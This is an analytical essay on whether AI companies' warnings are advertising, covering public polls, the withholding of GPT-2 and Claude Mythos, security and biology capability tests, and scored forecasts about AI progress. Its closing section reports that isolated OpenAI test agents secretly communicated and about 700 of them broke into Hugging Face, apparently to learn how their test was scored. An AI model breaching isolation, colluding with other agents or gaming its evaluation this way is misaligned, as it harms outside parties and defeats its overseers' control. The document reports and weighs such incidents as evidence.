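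| Poll | Date | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News | October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Quinnipiac University | September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

People can be concerned about an outcome they think unlikely, which probably explains much of the gap between the last two figures. The Yahoo News poll also included a question closer to capability, and 63% of the same respondents thought AI was likely to become so advanced that humans could no longer control it. That is ten points higher than the share who expected it to destroy humanity, so some people seem to expect very powerful AI without expecting it to kill them.

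Landymore (2026) wrote in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that a Politico poll in September 2026 showed most Americans accepting AI leaders' claim that their technology could destroy humanity. But most people in the Yahoo News poll had called that outcome likely almost a year earlier, so the September warnings can't have created the belief.

Quinnipiac also asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53% expected more harm than good, little changed from March. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports 55% for March, up 11 points from April 2025. A slight majority in the March poll also said AI was developing faster than they had expected. Some of the concern may therefore be a response to AI's progress, which people could have noticed without any warning.

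### Whether people trust the companies that warn them

Warnings from AI companies presumably work as advertising only if people believe them. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% said they were concerned about human survival. Those shares add up to 147%, so at least 47% of Americans must hold both views.

They may have learned the fear from others, such as academics or journalists. Distrust may also cause fear, because a powerful technology is more frightening in the hands of careless or greedy people. In the same poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

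Many Americans also distrust the companies' motives. In May 2026 CBS News (2026) asked Americans what AI companies were trying to achieve by encouraging people to use AI. Respondents said yes to giving themselves more power and to replacing human workers at a rate of 78% each, compared with 71% for scientific and medical advances and 68% for making tasks easier. The question was about why companies promote AI, though, and someone who thinks they want power could still believe that their warnings are sincere.

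The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* reports that Americans view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they think AI research is causing unintended consequences. Ratings of AI scientists did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025. People who already think AI's makers are careless may take a warning from them as an admission of carelessness, and think no more highly of the product.

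## GPT-2 and Claude Mythos, two models withheld as too dangerous

Polls can show whether people believe AI companies' warnings, but not whether they should. That is easier to judge when a company warns about a single model. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 but held it back because people might misuse it, and Anthropic did the same with Claude Mythos in 2026. Both companies described a powerful product that almost nobody could try, so critics had good reason to suspect the warnings were advertising. Outsiders have since been able to check much of what the companies said.

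### What OpenAI said about GPT-2 and what it released

GPT-2 was a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI reported in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that the model could continue a text coherently for a page or more. It could also answer questions, summarise and translate a little, with no special training for these tasks. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and produce abuse and spam cheaply, so in February it published only a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

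OpenAI was fairly modest about what GPT-2 could do. It admitted that the model repeated itself, sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and gave reasonable results only about half the time even on popular topics. It called the decision to withhold the model an experiment and was "not sure that it is the right decision today". But the announcement ended by inviting people excited by such models to apply for a job at OpenAI, so it was at least partly a recruitment advertisement.

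In May, OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger and larger versions and watching for misuse after each one. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values it learns in training.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the version released | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | About a quarter |
| August | 774 million | About half |
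| November | 1.5 billion | All of it |

### Researchers' reactions to the withholding

In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, published the day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard (2019) wrote that academics who worked on language had reacted mostly negatively. They complained that the model was only a bigger version of an earlier one, and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate media hype. Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, disagreed with the first complaint. Every layperson he had spoken to was amazed, and he thought showing what is possible matters more than a clever new algorithm.

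Howard was undecided about whether withholding the model was right. He estimated that another organisation could train a similar one in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that after some trial and error. A foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could easily pay this, while many of the small groups that might build defences could not. But a delay of a few months would give people time to prepare.

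He was right that others could copy the model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report on the episode, describes replications of GPT-2 that year by a student in Munich and a group of students at Brown University. The Munich student, Connor Leahy, decided not to publish his version after talking to other researchers. The Brown group published theirs, partly to show that replication was feasible.

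MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) collected opinions in August on the decision to withhold the full model. Some researchers had dismissed the decision as a publicity stunt. Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown group, argued that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. Oren Etzioni, whose own institute had released a model in stages, applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Others defended OpenAI, as The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* did.

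GPT-2 was easy to copy, so withholding it probably achieved little. That doesn't show the model was harmless, because a dangerous text generator would be more of a problem if anyone could build one for $100,000.

### What people did with GPT-2

OpenAI gave four research organisations access to the larger versions before releasing them to the public. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain prompted GPT-2 with the openings of real New York Times articles, picked the best few continuations, and asked people whether they were credible. About 66% found the 355-million-parameter version's output credible. Around 75% said the same of the two largest versions, a figure statistically similar to that for the real articles. When Kreps and McCain stopped picking the best continuations, the largest version, which was still withheld, scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, and the next largest,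 released in August, scored 6.72. The small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the largest version.

Another partner, a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute, trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies. So OpenAI was right that the model could write plausible fake news and that people could adapt it for harmful purposes.

OpenAI was much less accurate about how soon people would misuse such models. When it released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had monitored forums where people organise disinformation and harassment, and had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam but no sign that anyone had written the code. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the threat from less skilled groups was "not as immediate as we previously thought". They also attributed the discussion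 of misuse to the media attention that followed the announcement. If they are right, the warning did advertise the model to people interested in misusing it, though those people turned out not to know how to use it.

Futurism concluded that OpenAI "may have overstated the threat". This is a fair verdict on the danger, but OpenAI's description of the model's abilities held up well. The verdict on the danger also calls for some caution, because OpenAI was judging its own decision, couldn't see what a government or a skilled criminal group was doing, and knew that several governments had experimented with such models. No one can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February. But the delay probably didn't prevent much misuse in its last few months, because the public already had the half-sized version and the Brown copy.

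*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that some researchers kept recommending staged release. Staged release works only if the company can keep the model secure. In 2022 Stability AI tried a similar approach with its image generator, Stable Diffusion, but somebody leaked the model 12 days after the first stage.

### What Anthropic said about Mythos

Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who helped write the GPT-2 announcement, later co-founded Anthropic. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that the company did not plan to make generally available. The company said the model had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It warned that AI could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting such flaws, and that other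 developers would soon have similar models.

Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had an equally good model. Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published in June 2026.

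The announcement was hard to check at the time because more than 99% of the flaws had not yet been fixed, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues, who tested the model for Anthropic, acknowledged the difficulty and published cryptographic hashes for some of the flaws they could not describe. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the hash, but changing even one letter of the document produces a different hash. When Anthropic publishes the report on one of these flaws, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the report has not changed since April.

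This prevents Anthropic from inventing a discovery afterwards, but a hash doesn't show whether the report is correct, so somebody still has to check that the flaw is real.

### Critics of the Mythos announcement

Nine days after the announcement, CSO Online's *Behind the Mythos hype, Glasswing has just one confirmed CVE* (2026) reported that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck had counted one confirmed CVE (an entry in the standard public catalogue of security flaws) for Glasswing. The number was low partly because software makers usually get about 90 days to repair a flaw before anyone publishes it.

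The security expert Bruce Schneier called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he complained that journalists had repeated Anthropic's claims until everyone accepted that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, "which is just not true". He thought the company's data was fishy and objected that the company was asking people to trust it. His complaint about journalists is very close to Vinsel's complaint about critics.

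Daniel Stenberg had better evidence than most critics. He leads the development of curl, a free program for transferring data that Apple has included in every version of macOS since 2001. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) stressed that he meant only one vulnerability ("singular one"). According to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Mythos had reported five problems in curl, of which three were false alarms, one was a harmless bug and one was a security flaw. In a passage that bubbles.town quotes, Stenberg concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing" and that he saw no evidence of Mythos finding more, or more advanced, problems than earlier tools. He also said that he signed a contract for access but never received it, and was eventually told that someone else could run the model for him.

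Five reports about one unusually well-examined program are not enough to show how good the model is. But Stenberg knew curl better than anyone Anthropic could have hired, and he had no reason to flatter the company or hide real flaws in his own code.

### What independent testers found

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested Mythos Preview and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level security puzzles. No model could do any of these puzzles before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network and asked models to take it over, a 32-step job that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

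Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, which involved an industrial system. A month later, the institute tested a newer version. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that the newer version took over the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial system in three of ten, and outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

These simulated networks were easier targets than a well-run company's network, since nobody was defending them and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. That is still a serious ability, and the comparison with other models was on equal terms.

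The institute's tests don't necessarily contradict Schneier, because they mostly measured whether models could use flaws to carry out a long attack, while he and Stenberg were talking about finding flaws in code. State of AI claims that the security firm Aisle reproduced Anthropic's discoveries with older, cheaper public models, and that the real change in 2026 was in exploiting flaws without human help. If so, Schneier could be roughly right about finding flaws, and Anthropic could also be right that Mythos was a large advance in attacking.

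Some evidence suggests that Mythos Preview is also better than Opus 4.6 at finding flaws. In its May update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic reported that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

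### Were the flaws real, and were they serious?

Anthropic sent some of the flaws to six outside security firms, which tried to reproduce each one. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) showed the following totals on 2 November, which cover all Claude models, not only Mythos.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 (94.2% of those checked) |
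| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to have been repaired | 629 |

Most of the possible flaws remain unchecked, but the thousands already confirmed are enough to support the basic claim. Anthropic paid the firms, and it defines a real flaw broadly, including those that maintainers already knew about or saw no need to fix. This may partly explain why Stenberg accepted only one report in five. Garrity also found that the published records were inconsistent. Around September, the dashboard showed 421 repaired flaws, while Anthropic's detailed list contained only 202, along with 245 that it had withdrawn.

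By November, maintainers had repaired only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Many maintainers are volunteers, some asked Anthropic to slow down, and the curl developers refused all security reports in July so that they could rest. The low repair rate therefore doesn't mean the flaws were imaginary. In October, Stenberg (2026) announced repairs for 22 more flaws in curl, one of which was only the third since 2021 that the project had rated as high severity. He did not say what had found them, so they are not evidence for Mythos, but they show that even curl had far more than one flaw left to find.

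Anthropic's claims about severity have held up less well. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that human experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. By May, outside firms and Anthropic had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos rated high or critical, and only 62.4% kept such a rating. Garrity then found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Anthropic had therefore exaggerated, though not enough to make "thousands" false. Mythos had rated 6,202 flaws in open-source software as high or critical by May, and if 62.4% of them kept such a rating, nearly 3,900 would remain.

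### Has the feared harm happened?

As with GPT-2, there was little sign of the danger in the first few months. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), published in July, counted 126 CVEs from Project Glasswing and found that attackers had used just one. Of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, attackers had used 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. Garrity judged AI's abilities here "overhyped relative to the evidence available today", but added that the risk was not imaginary. Recorded Future (2026), a security company, also found that attackers in the first half of the year mostly used AI to add to their existing methods.

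But Garrity's figures are a weak test of the warning. Anthropic feared what attackers would do with such a model, and the figures cover flaws that defenders found first. The small number of attacks in those months is what we would expect whether the restriction worked or the danger was exaggerated. A company that withholds a model can always take credit when nothing goes wrong, which is a good reason to judge its warning mainly by what the model can do.

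A better test of the danger would be to give everyone the model, and Anthropic has done this only in part. In May it said that no company had strong enough safeguards to release such a model. Less than three weeks later, *Anthropic Debuts New "Safe" Mythos AI Model* (Mallett, 2026) reported a public launch with restrictions. Built In's *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?* describes the public version, Claude Fable 5, as safer. The quick change is a little suspicious, but a model that blocks dangerous requests is a different product from one that doesn't. In October, six months after the first warning, Anthropic was still separating the public from security professionals, who could apply for three new levels of access with fewer blocks on models including Mythos 5.1.

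### Did holding Mythos back cost money?

Anyone who thinks the restriction was a sales technique has to explain why Anthropic turned away paying customers. The company kept its most capable model off general sale for about two months. It also promised partners up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source security.

The sacrifice was probably smaller than it looks. The $100 million values the free use at Anthropic's own prices, which may be well above what it costs to run the model. After the free period, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens. Companies often give large customers a free trial, and these partners included Apple and JPMorganChase. By May, Anthropic had also launched Claude Security, a tool that uses its public models to find flaws for business customers. Outsiders don't know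 how much business the announcement brought in or how much the delay lost, so the revenue argument doesn't settle what Anthropic's motives were.

### Why people could check the second warning

| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Feared misuse | Fake news, impersonation, spam | Attacks on computer systems |
| Wait for a public version | Nine months for the full model | About two months, with restrictions |
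| Early outside tests | Four research partners, and copies by students | Partner companies, security firms and a government institute |
| Ability confirmed | Text about as credible as real news, after selection | Thousands of real flaws, and attacks on weakly defended networks |
| Exaggerated | How soon people would misuse it | How severe many of the flaws were |

OpenAI's warning was mainly a prediction about how people would use GPT-2. Whether the model would lead to a flood of fake news depended on how many people wanted to produce it, whether they had the skill, and whether using GPT-2 was cheaper than paying human writers. OpenAI couldn't learn this by testing the model, so it had to wait and watch forums for signs of misuse.

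Anthropic's central claim was about flaws in other people's software, such as browsers, and the developers can check for those flaws without trusting Anthropic. Fixing a flaw also means changing the code, and anyone can see that change if the software is open source. The AI Security Institute could give Mythos and rival models the same tasks, so its results also addressed whether Mythos was better. Because Anthropic gave numbers, Garrity could show where they did not match.

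GPT-2 was easier to check in one respect, because OpenAI eventually published the whole model and anyone who doubted its account could download GPT-2 and try it. People outside Anthropic's programmes cannot do that with the unrestricted Mythos, and Stenberg's experience suggests that the people best placed to find fault didn't always get access.

Schneier may well be right that Project Glasswing was excellent publicity, but the flaws are also real. A locksmith who shows a bank's directors that he can open their vault in a minute gives them both an accurate warning and an excellent reason to hire him, whatever his motive. Mythos put software companies in the bank's position, because they could pay to use the same skill that threatened their products to repair them. GPT-2's warning was less useful as advertising, since a newspaper worried about fake articles had little reason to buy a model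 that writes them.

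## Capability claims made since 2023 and what happened

Critics of extinction warnings often say that the same people have been wrong before, and defenders reply that the sceptics have been wrong too. Jones compares the September 2026 warnings with Bill Gates's claim in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years, and Elon Musk's prediction fifteen years ago that someone would walk on Mars within ten years. But those were optimistic promises rather than warnings, and a list of only failed predictions can't show how often anyone is right.

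### How to score a claim

A fairer test uses specific, dated claims from both warners and sceptics, with the criteria for success set before anyone checks the results. Claims whose dates have not passed cannot be scored yet, however unlikely they look.

Claims tend to get bolder as people repeat them, so a scorer should judge Amodei's 2023 warning about biological weapons by his written testimony. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, given to a US Senate committee that July, Anthropic's chief executive saw a "substantial risk" that, without suitable guardrails, AI would within two to three years be able to supply all the steps that attackers could not find on Google or in textbooks (Amodei, 2023). The spoken version quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* omits the condition about guardrails. IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology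 could be used to create bioweapons* also omits the word "risk", and reports that Amodei predicted malicious actors could use AI in this way.

The measure also has to last until the claim is due. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, forecasts that AI could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. The best Claude model of early 2026 could manage tasks that take about 12 hours, and the figure had been doubling roughly every four months. If that continues, the length after m months will be

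12 hours × 2^(m/4)

After a year, that gives 96 hours, or more than two working weeks. But METR, the non-profit that makes these measurements, found that Claude Mythos Preview could already work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its existing tasks could measure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* likewise found that evaluations meant to challenge AI for years now do so for only months.

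Forecasts that give a probability need a different method. One common choice is the Brier score,

(p − x)²

where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, so someone who gave a 70% chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Amodei's "substantial risk" can't be scored this way because it has no number. Evan Hubinger did give a number, putting the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. But if humanity is still here in 2036, a forecast of 10% will score 0.01 and a forecast of 1% will score 0.0001, both of which look excellent, and in the other case nobody will be left to do the scoring. For now, one can only check the capabilities that such a warning implies.

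The table applies this method to eight claims. They are too few, and too deliberately chosen, to show which side is right more often.

| When | Who | Claim | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Marcus | AGI is not that close | No date | Has held so far |
| Mid-2023 | A US Air Force colonel | An AI drone killed its operator in a simulation | Described as a past event | False |
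| July 2023 | Amodei | Without guardrails, a substantial risk that AI can supply every missing step of a biological attack | July 2025 to July 2026 | Fell short for novices in 2025, open for later models |
| July 2023 | Amodei | AI may bring extraordinary insights in many sciences | July 2025 to July 2026 | Partly true, and slightly late |
| 2023 | Hanna and Bender | Language models cannot reason | Described as a present fact | Overtaken |
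| April 2026 | Anthropic | Doubling the pace of AI progress would take about ten times the productivity gain seen so far | No date | Probably too cautious |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | AI could do tasks that take a person weeks | 2027 | Not yet due |
| October 2026 | Jones | There is no evidence of recursive self-improvement | Described as a present fact | Right about the full process, wrong about its early stages |

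### The drone that did not kill its operator

At a two-day summit held by the Royal Aeronautical Society in Britain, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone "killed" the operator who was getting in its way. The story spread widely online. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that the society published a correction on 2 June 2023, in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson said the service had not conducted any such simulations (Task & Purpose, 2023).

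Doctorow was therefore right to use the story as an example of AI hype. Anyone who believed it had to believe that the Air Force already had a drone that could work out that its operator was an obstacle and act on that. Hamilton added that nobody would need to run the experiment to see the problem. He may be right about machines with badly chosen goals, but a thought experiment isn't evidence that any existing machine could do what he described.

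### The forecast about biological weapons

A trial in the summer of 2025, at the start of Amodei's two-to-three-year period, tested something close to his forecast. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI, while the rest could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were switched off, so the trial came close to Amodei's condition that there be no guardrails.

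Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show that AI made a difference to success rates. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any other resource, including any single AI model. Biology experts and forecasters with strong track records had predicted that 27% of novices would succeed with AI and 12% without it.

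However, because only nine people finished, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The AI group did get further, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that combined all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

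Amodei's forecast therefore looks too high for novices using the models of mid-2025, which did not supply all the missing pieces. The trial provides much less evidence about people with training or about the models of July 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. However, they provided a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to set up, and they simplified some of the tasks.

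Anthropic's own assessments since then are more alarming. In its September 2026 *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, the company treated the model as having reached the lower of its two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns existing weapons. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic judged in November that its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns new weapons. These ratings fit Amodei's forecast better than the trial does, but they come from his own company, which may treat a model as dangerous out of caution. Repeating the trial with 2026 models would be a better test.

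The absence of a biological attack also doesn't show whether Amodei's forecast was right. He forecast what AI would be able to do without restrictions, and companies have since added them.

### Mathematics and the claim that AI cannot reason

Amodei made a second forecast in the same testimony, which attracted less attention. He wrote that in two to three years AI "may facilitate extraordinary insights" across many fields of science and engineering. In the autumn of 2026, AI facilitated such insights in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

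In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million-dollar prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", reaching infinite speed. OpenAI's computer-checked proof shows that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, and that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of taking up the method after hearing about his unpublished work. According to the article, OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied an important part of the idea.

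A result from October is better evidence of what AI can do without help. It concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which consists of a list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no choices. The task is to find out whether any set of choices satisfies every condition. With n choices there are 2^n combinations, so 100 choices give more than a million million million million million. There are better methods than trying every combination, but according to the Exponential Time Hypothesis the time that any method needs in the worst cases must still grow at least as fast as

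2^(cn)

for some fixed number c greater than zero. Much of theoretical computer science relied on this being true. AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it by finding methods whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. Lance Fortnow (2026), a computer scientist, writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, Anthropic reported that one of its models had found the core of its method with no human input.

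These results are hard to reconcile with Hanna and Bender's claim that language models cannot reason. Experts had believed the hypothesis for decades, and the models could not have copied a refutation that nobody had published. One can still argue that the models don't understand what they are doing, but that is a claim about what goes on inside them, not about which problems AI can solve.

Famous successes can give a misleading idea of how often AI succeeds. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts reporting solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so the model solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Solving or advancing 372 research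 problems is still extraordinary.

These results came two or three months after the period in Amodei's forecast ended. They also come from two closely related fields where a computer can check the work, rather than from many sciences.

### Whether AI is improving itself

Jones asked what evidence there was for recursive self-improvement, the process that Hubinger thinks could lead to extinction, and answered, "There is none." Anthropic defines this process as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with no human help. The company wrote in June, "We are not there yet", so it agrees with Jones about the full process. But Hubinger's warning was about the next ten years, so it also matters whether AI is taking over parts of the work. There was public evidence of this before Jones's article appeared on 8 October.

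Anthropic described an experiment in which Claude-powered agents worked on an open problem in AI safety: how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected performance. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

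In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from work records, messages and documents, and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then studied how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated them. On this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, but did none of the work entirely by itself. "Led" means that it did most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised.

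The estimate has weaknesses, since Anthropic's own model did the rating and the company, which is preparing to sell shares, benefits from impressive numbers. The rise since February is more informative than the 26%, because if the model rates too high, it probably did so in February too.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, provide evidence from outside the large AI companies. They tested whether models can choose good experiments, part of what researchers call taste. The model being tested described an experiment, a second AI wrote and ran the code, and the first model read the results and decided what to try next. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and gave them the same coding assistant. There were eight problems, on subjects such as selecting training data, and each attempt could use up to 40 hours of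 computing on one powerful chip. They then calculated

compute multiplier = hours of computing the best expert needed / hours the model needed

to reach the same score. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37, and an attempt cost about a thirtieth as much as a human one. The figure for the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

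The quality of the models' final results improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of speeding up. Models were also worse than the human experts at telling a real improvement from random variation. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model examine 540 of the models' solutions, and it found none with a major component new to the research literature. The human experts' solutions contained no such component either.

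On TasteVal's problems, the best model did better than the best human expert at a skill that a self-improving AI would need. This does not show a model improving itself, because people chose every problem and the experiments were tiny compared with training a leading model.

METR published stronger evidence in November, after Jones had written. From August to October it studied Anthropic using private data and interviews with staff. A summary by Globaia says that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. On a simple reading, progress without AI's help would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before. Most of the gain came from AI assisting researchers, and AI could not yet by itself make very significant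 contributions to the most important parts of training.

Anthropic seems to have underestimated this effect earlier in the year. It had said that its new model made staff about four times as productive, and that doubling overall progress would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it had observed. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned both figures. The researcher thought the first was too high, and Anthropic later said that the true gain was probably somewhat lower. The researcher also guessed that a fivefold gain in the speed of researchers' work would be enough to double progress. Six months later progress had roughly doubled, and it is hard to believe that staff had become forty times as productive. So Anthropic probably overstated how much AI was helping its staff and understated how close AI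 was to speeding up overall progress.

People disagree about what METR's findings mean. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes each speedup will produce the next, and a single doubling is not enough evidence to establish this.

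Jones's complaint about secrecy is better supported. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. *When AI Builds AI*, published in January by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had concluded that the existing evidence was not good enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that the public depended on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. METR's access was a large improvement, but outsiders still have to take much of its conclusion on trust.

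### What happened when Epoch AI gave models its own work

AI's results in mathematics do not mean that it can easily do ordinary office research. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two are roughly equal on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores.

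The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. They did well on one task, analysing a data centre, where two Claude models were as good as a contractor.

These results are compatible with the mathematical ones, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct but not whether a research report has found the important point. In mathematics, a company can therefore run thousands of agents and keep whatever works. TasteVal hints at the same difference. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of their problems, the compute multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, though four problems are too few to be sure of the effect.

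Epoch AI's result also supports Marcus's remark to the Senate that AGI was not that close, since three and a half years later the best models still could not match the staff of one research organisation. Marcus gave no date, so nobody can say when his claim would have failed. But anyone who took "human-competitive" in the pause letter to mean that AI would soon equal people at everything was wrong. Claims about jobs have also had mixed results. AI has done more of programmers' work than Doctorow expected, but it has replaced far fewer workers than others feared.

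### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' computer security skills when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They mostly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

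Leigh Phillips, who defends the extinction warnings in Jacobin, counts the break-in as evidence that the danger could be real. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Someone who thinks warnings are advertisements can take that phrase as a boast to customers that OpenAI's agents can work together in large numbers and get into another company's systems.

The break-in happened, and an outside organisation investigated it, whether or not the publicity helped OpenAI. The incident also exposed the company to legal costs. The Los Angeles Times reported in November that California was suing OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

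Like the drone in Hamilton's 2023 story, the agents got round restrictions in pursuit of a goal. This gives people who worry about such behaviour a real case to cite, though it does not make the story true.

### Greater capability and the risk of extinction

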